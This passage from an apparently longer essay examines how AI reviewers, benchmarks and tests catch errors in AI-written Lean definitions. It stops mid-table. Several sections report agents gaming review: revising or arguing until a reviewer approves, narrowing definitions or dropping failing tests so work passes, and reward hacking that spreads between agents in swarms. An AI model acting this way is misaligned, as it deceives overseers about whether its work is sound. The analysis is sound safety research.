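Specific instructions should help with the pull request that contains `BoundedFun`, `EvenNat` and the restricted `IsPrime`. A model asked whether `BoundedFun` looks right may just see a familiar name and symbols, as a hurried person would. If it is asked to find a function that the definition wrongly admits, it will probably try f(x) = x. The rubric on reuse should lead a model to `EvenNat`. The change to `IsPrime` is harder to catch, because its worst effects are on theorems that the pull request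 doesn't touch.

Tau Ceti can start these reviews automatically, but this is currently switched off, and people run them from the command line. Contributors can run the same review on their own Claude or Codex subscription and decide whether to publish the verdicts, so they can fix problems before anyone else spends time on the code.

It also lets an agent keep revising until the reviewer approves. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain error one time in five. If each revision gets an independent review, an agent that never fixes the error has about an even chance of getting it past the reviewer within three attempts. In practice, a model will often repeat its verdict on similar code, which lowers the chance. But the agent can also learn from the comments which wording the reviewer accepts. When Meta's agents translated textbooks, they found subtler ways around stricter reviewers.

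Tau Ceti also has prototype tools for evaluating the reviews themselves. Human and AI judges compare reviews in A/B tests to measure how the choice of model or rubric affects quality. A separate repository, TauCetiData, stores the AI reviews and data for evaluating them. The documentation gives no figures yet for how many errors the reviews catch or how often they block sound work. A/B tests alone wouldn't supply these figures, because they measure which review the judges prefer, and the judges may miss an error that both reviews missed. Estimating a catch rate requires giving the reviewers code with known errors.

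Other libraries are trying similar arrangements. EpsilonEridani, listed on Reservoir, builds on Tau Ceti and has copied its division of work. AINTLIB, a number theory library, relies on a group of Claude agents. One coordinates the work and reviews generalizations, while others clean up results, generalize them or split long proofs. AINTLIB's stated standards are "deliberately relaxed", and it allows `sorry` in its main branch to mark unfinished work.

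### Comparing Lean statements with their sources

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how well AI models find errors of meaning. It contains 197 test cases from 18 Lean projects, including those on sphere packing, Fermat's Last Theorem and Carleson's theorem. Each case pairs a mathematical claim or definition with the Lean code that is supposed to express it. The two match in 87 cases and differ in the other 110.

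Most of the cases come from real repairs. Qiu and colleagues searched the projects' histories for changes that suggested a misformalization and recovered the code from before and after each one. For example, the title of one change in FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning theory, mentioned fixing "vacuity".

The theorem is about sums of random quantities that arrive one at a time. In a series of bets on coin tosses, for example, let F_k be everything known after k tosses, and let X_k be the gain on the next toss. The game is fair if the expected value of X_k, given F_k, is 0. The theorem also requires X_k to be known after toss k + 1, that is, measurable with respect to F_{k+1}.

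The earlier Lean version required X_k to be known after toss k, which is one step too soon. If you already know a quantity, its expected value is the quantity itself, so the conditions combine badly:

```
X_k is already known from F_k:   E[X_k | F_k] = X_k
The game is fair:                E[X_k | F_k] = 0
Therefore:                       X_k = 0
```

The theorem therefore covered only games in which, with probability 1, nobody ever wins or loses anything. Its proof was valid, and each condition looks like one a textbook might contain. The repair changed k to k + 1 in the measurability condition.

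A reviewer can't find this error by reading the theorem alone, because the condition is inside a definition. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave the models the definitions that each statement depends on, and left out the proofs. For FormalSLT, this reduced a project of 119 Lean files to about 10 declarations.

Qiu and colleagues tested six models with two prompts. The "Direct" prompt asks in one sentence whether the Lean code faithfully states the mathematical claim. The "ReForm" prompt requires the model to list the parts of the claim and of the Lean statement, compare them and explain every mismatch. The table shows the results for the three largest models. Its counts are reconstructed from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall, and exclude answers that the researchers couldn't parse.

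| Model | Prompt | Mismatches caught | Correct cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Direct | 89 of 110 | 12 of 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | ReForm | 101 of 109 | 39 of 85 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Direct | 61 of 110 | 9 of 86 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ReForm | 82 of 108 | 13 of 84 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Direct | 46 of 108 | 10 of 85 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | ReForm | 60 of 108 | 15 of 83 |

GPT-6.1 Sol with the Direct prompt had the highest accuracy (0.827) and the highest F1 score (0.844). F1 combines the share of mismatches that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Because most cases are mismatches, a program that called every case a mismatch would have an F1 of 0.717 but an accuracy of only 0.558. The best model is clearly better than that, though F1 makes the gap look smaller than it is.

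All three models caught more mismatches with the longer prompt, but they also flagged more correct cases. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 12 more mismatches but raised 27 more false alarms. This matters for Tau Ceti, whose adversarial rubrics also push models to find fault. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught 21 more mismatches with only 4 more false alarms, so a rubric that suits one model may not suit another.

### What the error rates mean for a library

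More than half of the cases in LeanReviewBench are wrong. In a library, we'd hope that most definitions are right, and this changes how useful a warning is. Suppose a library receives 1,000 new definitions, of which 50 are wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviews them with the same error rates as on the benchmark:

| Result for 1,000 definitions, 50 of them wrong | Direct | ReForm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definitions caught | 40 | 46 |
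| Wrong definitions missed | 10 | 4 |
| Correct definitions flagged | 133 | 436 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 23% | 10% |

On the benchmark, 88% of the model's warnings with the Direct prompt were right. Here only 23% are, because there are 19 correct definitions for every wrong one, and the model can raise a false alarm on each correct one.

The review is still useful. Among the 827 definitions that the model passes with the Direct prompt, only about 1.2% are wrong, compared with 5% before the review. If a person needs 20 minutes to check a definition, checking the 173 flagged ones takes about 58 hours, while checking all 1,000 takes 333. A larger share of the warnings is correct when errors are more common. If 14% of the definitions were wrong, as in the audit of *Formal Conjectures*, nearly half of the warnings would be correct, though the model would miss about 27 errors.

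False alarms do more damage in a library where no person checks them. An agent that receives "changes requested" for a correct definition may change it until the reviewer accepts it, and the result may be wrong. With the ReForm prompt, an agent would receive 436 such requests, nearly nine for each wrong definition. An author agent therefore needs a way to contest a warning, and Tau Ceti's process includes one. But an agent that argues well can persuade a reviewer to withdraw a correct warning.

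*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a planned library, AutoIP, for inverse problems, in which one infers causes from measured effects, as in medical imaging. It proposes that human reviewers confirm that each statement matches its source, and that nobody read the proofs. This review would not depend on a model's error rate, but people would have to check all 1,000 definitions.

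The benchmark's error rates may not carry over to a real library, for several reasons:

- Most of the errors are ones that somebody had already found and repaired. Errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to see, so the true catch rate could be lower.
- Many of the correct cases are repaired versions of wrong ones. An ordinary correct definition may be easier to recognize, so there could be fewer false alarms.
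- Three projects supplied 94 of the 197 cases, and the before and after versions of the same code make up 138.
- The benchmark counts a statement as a mismatch if it is strictly stronger than its source. A library would often welcome a more general theorem.

The reference answers also come partly from a model. GPT-6 Astra proposed a label for each case. A person chose the label when Astra was unsure or when its answer conflicted with the project's history, for instance when it judged a repaired version to be wrong. If Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which both come from OpenAI, miss the same error, the benchmark can count Sol's answer as correct. The project histories reduce this risk, but 59 of the cases have no earlier or later version to compare with.

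### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A reviewer's explanation matters as much as its verdict, because the author uses it to fix the code. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 101 correct warnings with the ReForm prompt, and its reasons agreed with the reference explanation in 92 of them. GPT-6 Astra also judged this agreement, so the result has the same weakness as the labels.

Qiu and colleagues describe one of the exceptions. A theorem about a cryptographic protocol was meant for finite integral domains, number systems in which every element has a negative and a product is zero only if one of its factors is. The Lean version allowed finite commutative semirings with a similar rule for products, which don't need to have negatives. GPT-6.1 Sol noticed the difference but dismissed it, claiming that any such finite semiring can be made into a field. It rejected the statement because of a separate concern about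 how the protocol's security was defined.

The claim is false. The numbers 0 and 1, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, meet all the Lean conditions. But 1 has no negative in this system, because 1 + x is 1 for every x and so never 0.

An agent that followed this review would have rewritten the security definition and left the real mismatch in place. The example also shows how strict the benchmark is. The Lean theorem allows more number systems than the source, but Qiu and colleagues point out that their example doesn't refute the protocol's security bound. If the bound holds for the additional systems, the Lean version is a generalization that a library might prefer.

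### Judging whether a pull request is ready to merge

A faithful definition can still be badly designed, and a reviewer has no source text against which to check the design. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether models can predict the decisions of Mathlib's human reviewers. They collected 15,895 versions of pull requests that had passed the build checks. A version counts as ready if Mathlib accepted it, and as not ready if its author later revised it or Mathlib never merged the pull request.

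The models saw the changed code, the surrounding files and summaries of Mathlib's guidelines on naming, style and documentation. Later stages added linter results, then the pull request's title and description. The models could not see reviewers' comments. Two coding agents could also search a copy of the library, which they would need to do to recognize `EvenNat` as a duplicate. Xie and colleagues tested each agent on 500 ready versions and 500 unready ones. The table shows the results when the models had all the information.

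| Agent | Ready versions recognized | Not-ready versions recognized | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 92% | 12% | 99.9% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 38% | 12% | 56% |

Codex called nearly everything ready. Its two recognition rates average 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Claude Code's figures are low largely because many of its answers were malformed or exceeded the five-minute limit. The agents' scores were somewhat more informative than their verdicts. Given a random ready version and a random not-ready one, Codex scored the ready one higher about 61% of the time, and Claude Code did so about 66% of the time when its answers were usable.

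Extra information hardly helped the agents. Codex recognized 15% of the not-ready versions when it had only the code, and slightly fewer when it also had the linter results and the description.

Xie and colleagues also had models choose between an early version of a pull request and the version that Mathlib finally accepted. This test is fairer in one way, because both versions contain the same mathematics. The researchers ran it only on four smaller models without access to the library. The best of these with full information, a DeepSeek model, preferred the accepted version in 51% of pairs.

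These results probably understate what current models can do, because Xie and colleagues published in May 2026 and ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off. Nobody has given Mathlib experts the same test. Some of the "not ready" versions may have needed only a change of name, and a person might have approved them too. Xie and colleagues checked 30 pull requests that Mathlib had never merged and found a documented technical concern in only 20. Pull requests can also close because the author loses interest or no reviewer has time. But leaving out all the unmerged pull requests barely changed the results.

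The models' explanations were also unreliable. Xie and colleagues took 12 correct "not ready" verdicts, three from each of four systems, and compared the reasons with what Mathlib's reviewers had written. Codex identified the reviewers' concern in two cases and part of it in the third. Claude Code identified part of it in all three of its cases. The other two systems gave unrelated or unsupported reasons in all six of their cases.

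Codex gave an "uncertain" verdict on 41 versions, and in these it raised the kind of concern that human reviewers also find easiest. It mentioned documentation in 31 of them and overlap with existing results in 12, but never how well the code fitted the surrounding interface.

GPT-6.1 Sol caught 81% of mismatches and Codex caught only 12% of the versions that weren't ready, but this is weak evidence that models are much better at checking meaning than at judging design, because GPT-6.1 Sol is a newer model and was allowed to reason. Ilin and Nugent provide better evidence. Their agents made the changes that an expert asked for but found almost no similar problems by themselves, and agents that can't find design flaws in their own code are unlikely to find them in other people's.

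Xie and colleagues suggest that models trained on such data could sort pull requests for human reviewers or serve as reward models, which score an agent's work during training. They don't want models to decide what Mathlib merges, partly because contributors learn from human review and the community uses it to reach agreement. If a reward model overlooks narrow definitions, training on its scores won't discourage an agent from writing them, and both may end up with the same weakness.

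### Review as a condition for finishing

Review can also be part of the process of writing the code. Nie and colleagues built FormaTheoria so that an agent can't declare its work finished until the work passes an independent review. The system wrote more than 994,000 lines of Lean on finite groups in about seven months, far more than a small team could have reviewed in that time.

Its reviewers use a different standard from LeanReviewBench's. They check whether the mathematical sources support a formal statement and whether any departure from them is justified, so they can accept a correction to a misprint in a book. They also consider the text around each statement, because an assumption, such as that all groups are finite, may be stated only at the start of a chapter.

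An experiment by Nie and colleagues shows why the review is necessary. When the system translated ten definitions and theorems without it, six of the translations were correct. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to nearly 90%. Even at the top of that range, a library of this size would contain thousands of errors without review.

FormaTheoria reviews a translation before building on it, so rejecting a statement wastes little effort. But approved definitions are frozen, so agents that later discover a wrongly approved one can't simply fix it.

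### AI reviewers in software companies

Software companies already use AI review on a large scale. At the company that told its developers to double their output, 84% of pull requests had an automated review by April 2026. The revert rate there was stable, but it doesn't measure how many defects the reviews missed.

Companies differ in how much authority they give the AI reviewer. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that a technical lead write a review policy in a file in the repository. The policy divides the review into separate passes for bugs, security, and agreement with the specification, plan and design principles. It also defines which findings are important and which are nitpicks. In this setup, the AI's findings neither approve nor block a change, and a person responsible for the code still has to approve it. Teams that want a stricter rule can have a program block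 the merge based on the number of serious findings.

*Review is the bottleneck now*, by the software company Rewind, describes an AI reviewer that looks at every pull request and is the only reviewer required for a limited set of low-risk changes. Rewind wants to save people's time for changes that need judgment, such as one that affects how the system keeps each customer's data separate.

These sources are a vendor's advice and a company's account of its own system, so they are better evidence of what companies do than of how well it works. Rewind's approach depends on identifying low-risk changes correctly, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. The repair of `to_cents` in the billing package changed one word, but it made refunds differ from charges in every shop that used the package. A reviewer given only this change would have rightly approved it, because the mistake was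 in a duplicate function in another file.

### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with 1,000 definitions, GPT-6.1 Sol with the Direct prompt missed 10 of the 50 wrong ones. A second model with the same error rates but independent mistakes would catch 8 of those 10, but it would also raise the number of false alarms from 133 to about 247.

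Real models lie somewhere in between, and none of these studies measures where. To find out, researchers could collect wrong definitions written by several models and have each model review all of them. If a model missed errors in its own definitions more often than equally subtle errors in other models' definitions, the difference would measure the shared blind spot.

A reviewer model is likely to share some of the author model's blind spots. Suppose an author model mishandles Lean's subtraction of natural numbers and writes p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n, as in the misleading Goldbach statement. A copy of the same model may well miss the error by reading the formula as p + q = n. AINTLIB has this weakness, since Claude agents both write and review its code. Tau Ceti's tool can run on Claude or Codex, so the reviewer can come from a different company than the author. This probably helps,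 but models from different companies are trained on many of the same textbooks and much of the same Lean code, so their mistakes won't be independent either.

The author's description can also mislead a reviewer. If the comment above `BoundedFun` describes f as bounded when a single number limits all its values, the reviewer may read that meaning into the code. One precaution is to have a model put the Lean code into words without seeing its name or comments, and then compare the result with the source. The model would describe `BoundedFun` as "every value of f is at most some number in size", which is true of every function. Qiu and colleagues removed comments from the code in their benchmark but kept the names.

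### How agents influence one another

When many agents maintain a library, they can also learn to cheat from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it. Of the agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

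Vaid's experiments did not involve Lean libraries, but agents working in a library have many opportunities to copy because they routinely look at existing code to see how to write something. If a reviewer accepts a definition that an agent narrowed to make a theorem provable, later agents can copy it as normal practice. One missed error could then lead to many more, and the estimate of 10 missed definitions in 1,000 would be too low because it assumes that errors don't spread.

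Rejecting the cheat gave little protection in Vaid's experiments. This suggests that a "block" verdict may keep a bad definition out of a library, but other agents may still learn the trick if they can read the rejected pull request. Maintainers could hide rejected work from agents, but the agents would then also miss the reviewer's explanation of what was wrong.

Teams of agents may also check less carefully than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined why teams sometimes act less safely on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less often and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, which suggests that having agents discuss one another's code may not be enough.

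Dividing a review into many parts could have a similar effect. Meta's textbook project had three AI judges for each statement, but only one judged whether it matched the book. Tau Ceti has many more rubrics, and the restricted `IsPrime` could still pass all of them. The new theorem about remainders is correct as stated, the definition has documentation, and no name has changed, so there is nothing to deprecate. But someone still has to check how the change affects the existing theorems.

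In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, naming a single agent as responsible for safety did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. A library could similarly make one reviewer responsible for the meaning of every definition that a pull request adds or changes, including the effect on existing theorems. That reviewer would still have its model's blind spots, but it could no longer assume that another agent had checked.

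## Testing definitions by proving things about them

Human and AI reviewers can both miss a wrong definition because they read into it what they expect to find. Tests are less vulnerable to this. A definition can't be proved, but an agent can try to prove that the Lean version satisfies facts mathematicians already know about the notion it is meant to capture. If a well-established fact is false for the Lean version, the definition is wrong.

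### Testing "bounded"

`BoundedFun` has its quantifiers in the wrong order, so every function counts as bounded. The simplest test that exposes this is a non-example, meaning an object that the definition should reject. The identity function, f(x) = x, is a good choice because it grows without limit. Under the correct definition, here called `BddFun`, a short proof shows that it isn't bounded:

```
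def BddFun (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop := ∃ M : ℝ, ∀ x, |f x| ≤ M
theorem not_bddFun_id : ¬ BddFun (fun x => x) := by
  rintro ⟨M, hM⟩
  have h : |(|M| + 1)| ≤ M := hM (|M| + 1)
  linarith [le_abs_self (|M| + 1), le_abs_self M]
```

The proof supposes that M is a bound and tries the input |M| + 1, which is greater than M. No such proof exists for `BoundedFun`. The agent can show this by proving that the identity satisfies `BoundedFun`, since the theorem `boundedFun_all` applies to every function. Failing to find a proof wouldn't be enough, because the agent might have missed one.

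Other tests give mixed results:

| Kind of test | Statement to prove | `BoundedFun` |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The sine function is bounded | Passes |
| Non-example | The identity function is not bounded | Fails |
| Standard property | The sum of two bounded functions is bounded | Passes |
| Second definition | f is bounded exactly when Mathlib counts its set of values as bounded | Fails |
| Special case | A polynomial is bounded exactly when it is constant | Fails |
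| Larger theorem | Every continuous periodic function is bounded | Passes |
| Larger theorem | Every bounded convex function on the real line is constant | Fails |

The three tests that `BoundedFun` passes all conclude that a function is bounded, which is true of every function under this definition. To catch a definition that admits too much, a test has to prove something that follows from boundedness or prove that some function is not bounded. Tests that conclude a function is bounded can catch a definition that admits too little. For example, a definition that required |f(x)| ≤ 1 would pass the test that the identity function is unbounded, but would fail a test that 2 sin x is bounded.

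Proving that a definition includes certain examples, and that everything it includes has a certain property, limits how wrong the definition can be but may not rule out every error. Suppose an agent defines "bounded" and proves that every continuous periodic function is bounded, and that f(x)/x tends to 0 whenever f is bounded. The definition could still wrongly include the square root of |x|, which is unbounded but grows slowly enough to satisfy the second theorem. Proving the definition equivalent to a correct one rules out such errors.

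Theorem statements need similar tests. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) swaps the quantifiers in the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a maximum. The correct version requires a single point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. The swapped version lets x depend on y, so choosing x = y proves it. One way to catch this error is to remove an essential hypothesis and check that the theorem becomes false. Without compactness, the correct version is false because f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but the swapped version is still provable.

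### Second definitions and special cases

An equivalence test needs a trusted, independently written second definition. `EvenNat` could be compared with Mathlib's `Even`, but a new notion often has no counterpart in Mathlib. An agent could write the second definition itself, but it might repeat a mistake from the first, and the two definitions would then be equivalent even though both were wrong.

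A known special case may be the best available test of a new and very general notion. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that proved a general theorem about spaces with a distance and a measure of volume, in which doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by at most a fixed factor. The project then derived from it the classical result that the Fourier series of a continuous periodic function converges to the function at almost every point.

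This derivation would have failed if the general definitions had contradicted one another or excluded the real line, but its success is little evidence that they are right for other spaces. The name of a special case can also mislead. The Lean theorem `classical_carleson` covers only continuous periodic functions, while Carleson's 1966 theorem covers all square-integrable ones. Becker and colleagues state this restriction plainly, but someone who saw only the name could miss it.

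### Errors in rare cases

*Formal Conjectures* asks contributors to supply proved tests with each new definition. The repository has 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop a definition's basic theory, together 36% of all its statements. About 98% of these have proofs in the repository. Lean can prove many simple tests automatically by computing the answer, for instance with the tactic `decide`.

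Well-chosen small examples catch many errors. One problem in the repository concerns splitting a group into pieces so that every element belongs to exactly one. The Lean version used a definition of partition that, for subgroups, only requires the pieces to generate the group. Consider the group with elements 0, a, b and a + b, in which adding any element to itself gives 0. The subgroups {0, a} and {0, b} generate the whole group, but neither contains a + b. A test that these two subgroups don't cover the group would have exposed the error.

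Other errors don't appear in small cases. Suppose an agent defines n to be prime if n is at least 2 and divides 2ⁿ − 2. Every prime has this property, and no composite number below 341 does. The definition therefore passes a test on every number from 2 to 340, but it wrongly includes 341 = 11 × 31.

Trying to prove a general property can expose such an error even if nobody knows where it is. For example, a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. An agent can't prove this for the faulty definition, which counts 341 as prime, because 341 divides 11 × 31 but neither factor. The agent might still take a long time to realize that the definition is at fault.

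### Who writes the tests

An agent that misunderstands a notion can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. If its definition `IsPrime` wrongly counts 1 as prime, then `isPrime_one`, the theorem that 1 is prime, would pass as a test. An agent can also drop a test it can't pass. If it fails to prove that the identity function is unbounded, it may replace that test with one about the sine function.

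It is safer to have someone other than the definition's author write the tests from a textbook before the definition exists, and to prevent the definition's author from editing them. The tests then stay in the library and run again whenever someone changes the definition.

Automated provers offer another check that doesn't depend on the author's choice of tests. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the *Formal Conjectures* repository and runs on new submissions before they are merged. People then inspect its results, which mainly reveal misformalizations. The paper doesn't break down the repository's 291 corrections by how people found them, so we can't compare this method with contributors' tests.

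A proof can succeed without revealing a mistake in the statement. The repository's version of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle, another AI prover, proved the statement without using that hypothesis, so its proof also covered the intended problem. Lean would also have accepted a proof that used the extra hypothesis.

### Software tests and their detection rates

Programmers have developed similar methods for code that they can test but not easily prove correct. In property-based testing, they state a property that should always hold, and a program checks it on many generated inputs. For `to_cents` in the billing package, the property could be that converting a whole number of cents to a decimal price and back returns the same number.

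The original `to_cents` gives the wrong result for three of the 99 prices from 0.01 to 0.99: 0.29, 0.57 and 0.58. A test that makes 100 random draws from these prices has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. The agent's own tests used only whole amounts, so they could not catch the error.

Random testing works much less well for the faulty definition of a prime, which is wrong for only three numbers up to 1,000 (341, 561 and 645). Testing 100 random numbers in this range has about a 26% chance of finding an error. Checking every number in the range would easily find one, but no program can check every real number, so testing `BoundedFun` requires proofs.

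Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A program makes small changes, called mutations, to the code and checks whether any test fails. The same method works for definitions. The table shows how four mutated versions of the correct definition of boundedness do on four tests.

| Changed definition | sin x is bounded | x is not | 2 sin x is | −x² is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers swapped | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
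| f(x) ≤ M, without the absolute value | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| \|f(x)\| ≤ 1 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| \|f(x)\| < M | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The tests on sin x and x together catch only one of the three real errors, while the tests on 2 sin x and −x² catch all three. The last change is harmless, because a function whose values are at most M in size also has values less than M + 1. Someone has to recognize such changes, or an agent may waste time looking for a test that can't exist.

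Mutation testing can also help when the original definition is wrong. Swapping the quantifiers in the wrong definition of `BoundedFun` produces the correct one. If an agent tests only the sine function, both versions pass, which shows that the tests don't distinguish them. Someone still has to decide which version is right.

In contract testing, the users of a package supply tests for the behavior they rely on, and the package's developers run them before each release. A shop could submit a test checking that refunding a 19.99 item returns exactly what the customer paid. This test would have passed while both functions in the billing package had the same bug, and failed as soon as the maintainer repaired only one of them. Projects that use a Lean library could also submit short theorems that must remain provable as the library changes, such as that 2 is prime. But users are unlikely to submit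 tests for cases they haven't thought of.

### Errors that appear when someone uses a theorem

Later work on a library also tests its definitions, even if nobody intends it to. Nie and colleagues describe a theorem from a book by Peterfalvi that their agents mistranslated by including its conclusions among its assumptions. This made the proof trivial, and Lean accepted it. The mistake was discovered when an agent needed the theorem for a later proof and could not apply it without first supplying the conclusions it was meant to provide. Another agent then compared the theorem with its later use and repaired it.

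Using a definition in proofs can expose errors that even a perfect comparison with the source would miss. Both books that define a "type I maximal subgroup" have the same misprint in one condition, naming the wrong group. The misprint carried over into the Lean version, and the agents got stuck on a proposition that depended on the definition. A person then traced the problem to the misprint.

Tau Ceti relies on this kind of evidence. According to its documentation, AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first and should gain trust as people and agents prove more theorems with them and connect them to other parts of mathematics. This is reasonable, but the variety of the theorems matters more than their number, since a thousand theorems concluding that some function is bounded would provide no evidence against `BoundedFun`.

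### Choosing which definitions to check

A large project may have thousands of declarations, so testing or reading all of them is impractical. Lean Compass, a program by Yanahama and Sannai, finds the ones that can affect a theorem's meaning. It is part of Lean Atlas, a tool that displays how a project's declarations depend on one another.

Every Lean declaration has a type and a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. So Lean Compass can skip proofs, but it has to follow both the types and the values of definitions, because a correct and an incorrect `IsPrime` have the same type, and only the value contains the condition on n. It always includes any axioms the project declares.

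For the main theorem of the Brownian Motion project, it selects 14 of 227 items for a person to check. The other 213 may still contain incorrect definitions, which would matter to anyone who imports those items for another purpose.

Yanahama and Sannai evaluated the program on selected theorems from six projects by counting the items before and after the selection:

| Project | Theorems | Average reduction |
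|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 8 | Over 99% |
| Carleson's theorem | 9 | 96% |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 94% |
| PhysLib (physics) | 5 | 69% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (a human-led project) | 6 | 60% |
| XMSS (cryptography) | 5 | 27% |

The reduction depends mainly on the ratio of theorems to definitions, so it also varies within projects. For the six theorems from the Fermat project, it ranged from 30% to 97%.

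The evaluation didn't measure how much reading time people saved or whether they found more errors. An experienced reviewer would have skipped the proofs anyway, so the main practical benefit may be that nobody has to compile the list by hand. The Carleson project, which has about 35,600 lines, achieved something similar by collecting the definitions behind its main theorems in a single 170-line file.

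### The classification of finite simple groups

Even a complete list of definitions can be too hard for most people to check. For example, Tau Ceti's statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The theorem says that every finite simple group is cyclic of prime order, an alternating group on at least five symbols, a member of one of sixteen families "of Lie type", or one of the 26 sporadic groups.

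Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, produced the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The proof has 43.1 million lines and, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, 2.05 million declarations. On Xena, Buzzard calls it by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

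His argument works well for some errors. For example, the sporadic group Co₁ is easy to confuse with Co₀, a related group that is twice as large and not simple. If the Lean definition of Co₁ had described Co₀ instead, the real Co₁ would be missing from the list, and Axiom's agents couldn't have proved the theorem without exploiting a bug in Lean.

In general, a proof that every A is a B is good evidence that the definition of B is not too narrow. It is also evidence that the definition of A is not too broad, because every extra A would have to be a B as well. It provides no protection against the opposite errors. For the classification, these could take several forms:

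- An entry on the list could be too broad. In the extreme case, a definition of "group of Lie type" that every finite group satisfied would make the theorem trivial.
- Two entries could have each other's names. The theorem says only that a group is one of those listed, so it would remain true if the definitions of Co₂ and Co₃ were exchanged. Anyone who imported Co₂ would get the wrong group.
- The definition of a finite simple group could be too narrow, which would leave fewer groups to classify. This is unlikely here, because "finite" and "simple" are basic notions that Mathlib already defines.

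The danger is greater if agents can edit definitions while searching for a proof, because broadening a definition can eliminate a difficult case. Locking the statement before the search begins prevents this, but doesn't correct a definition that was too broad from the start.

### Testing the sporadic groups

Testing the groups on the list directly can fill most of these gaps. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and eight infinite families. It proves the order (number of elements) of each group and, apart from known exceptions in some families, that the group is simple.

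A sporadic group can be identified by its order once it is known to be simple. The classification of finite simple groups implies that order determines the group except in two situations, neither of which involves a sporadic group. One is a pair of groups with 20,160 elements each, and the other involves two of the families of Lie type. Counting certain classes of elements of order 2 distinguishes the groups in both cases. If an agent proved that Tau Ceti's version of Co₂ is simple and has 42,305,421,312,000 elements, the proof would rule out a mix-up with Co₃, which has 495,766,656,000.

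Such tests are particularly useful for a group defined by generators and relations. For example, the conditions a² = 1, b³ = 1 and (ab)⁵ = 1 define a simple group with 60 elements. Replacing the 5 with a 4 gives a group with 24 elements that isn't simple, and replacing it with a 6 gives an infinite group. A reviewer could easily miss a wrong exponent in a much longer list of conditions, but trying to prove the group's order would expose it.

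van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, defined most of the six sporadic groups known as the pariahs in this way, as part of an earlier Lean statement of the classification. That library used an axiom that could prove any proposition, so that the authors could omit proofs. With such an axiom, an agent could prove both that a group has 60 elements and that it doesn't, so passing a test would mean nothing.

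Höhn's groups are separate from Tau Ceti's, so his proofs don't automatically apply there. Someone would have to prove that the corresponding groups are isomorphic (have the same structure). Höhn also lists another Lean repository that proves the order and simplicity of 14 sporadic groups, including two that his own work lacks. Together, his work and that repository cover 17 of the 26 sporadic groups, but not the Monster.

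Guu's moonshine theorem tests the definition of the Monster in a different way, by proving that groups from two separate repositories are isomorphic. Two such different constructions seem unlikely to produce the same wrong group by accident, unless both had collapsed to something trivial. A proof of the group's order would rule that out. But Guu warns that an isomorphism doesn't guarantee that the objects on either side are the intended ones, because an error in defining V♮ or its symmetries could change the theorem's meaning.

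Höhn's own verification shows that a check can be less independent than it sounds. The tool comparator accepted all 911 declarations he selected, but the reference and submitted versions both imported the same release of his library. Höhn explains that this confirms agreement with the library's own formal statements, not with a specification someone else wrote.

### The Hodge conjecture

The proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions, partly because Mathlib lacks notions such as the cycle class map, which connects geometric subsets of a space with its cohomology. The conjecture is still open, so it has no proof to provide the kind of evidence Buzzard describes.

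Known results related to the conjecture could serve as tests instead. Lefschetz proved the conjecture for classes that correspond to subsets of one dimension less than the whole space, so an agent should be able to derive this case from the Lean definitions. The version with whole-number coefficients in place of fractions is false, so an agent should be able to disprove it. Formalizing either result would be a substantial project, and passing both tests would still leave most of the conjecture's cases unchecked.

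If an agent proves or disproves the Lean statement, the result could come from an error in those 10,000 lines. *Formal Conjectures* therefore requires people to inspect any claimed solution to an open problem, even after Lean accepts the proof.

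## Rules for where agent-written work may go

Few contributions can get as much attention as a claimed solution to an open problem. A community that receives more agent-written code than it can check has to decide what to accept, where to put it and what to promise the people who use it.

### Four arrangements for Lean code

People curate Mathlib, while AI writes and reviews Tau Ceti, a separate library. Lean Pool and Palomar both collect independent projects, but Lean Pool keeps its projects working as Lean changes and Palomar records fixed versions. A proposal called merely-true would merge anything that compiles.

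| | Who may submit | Who reviews | What users can expect | What happens to bad material |
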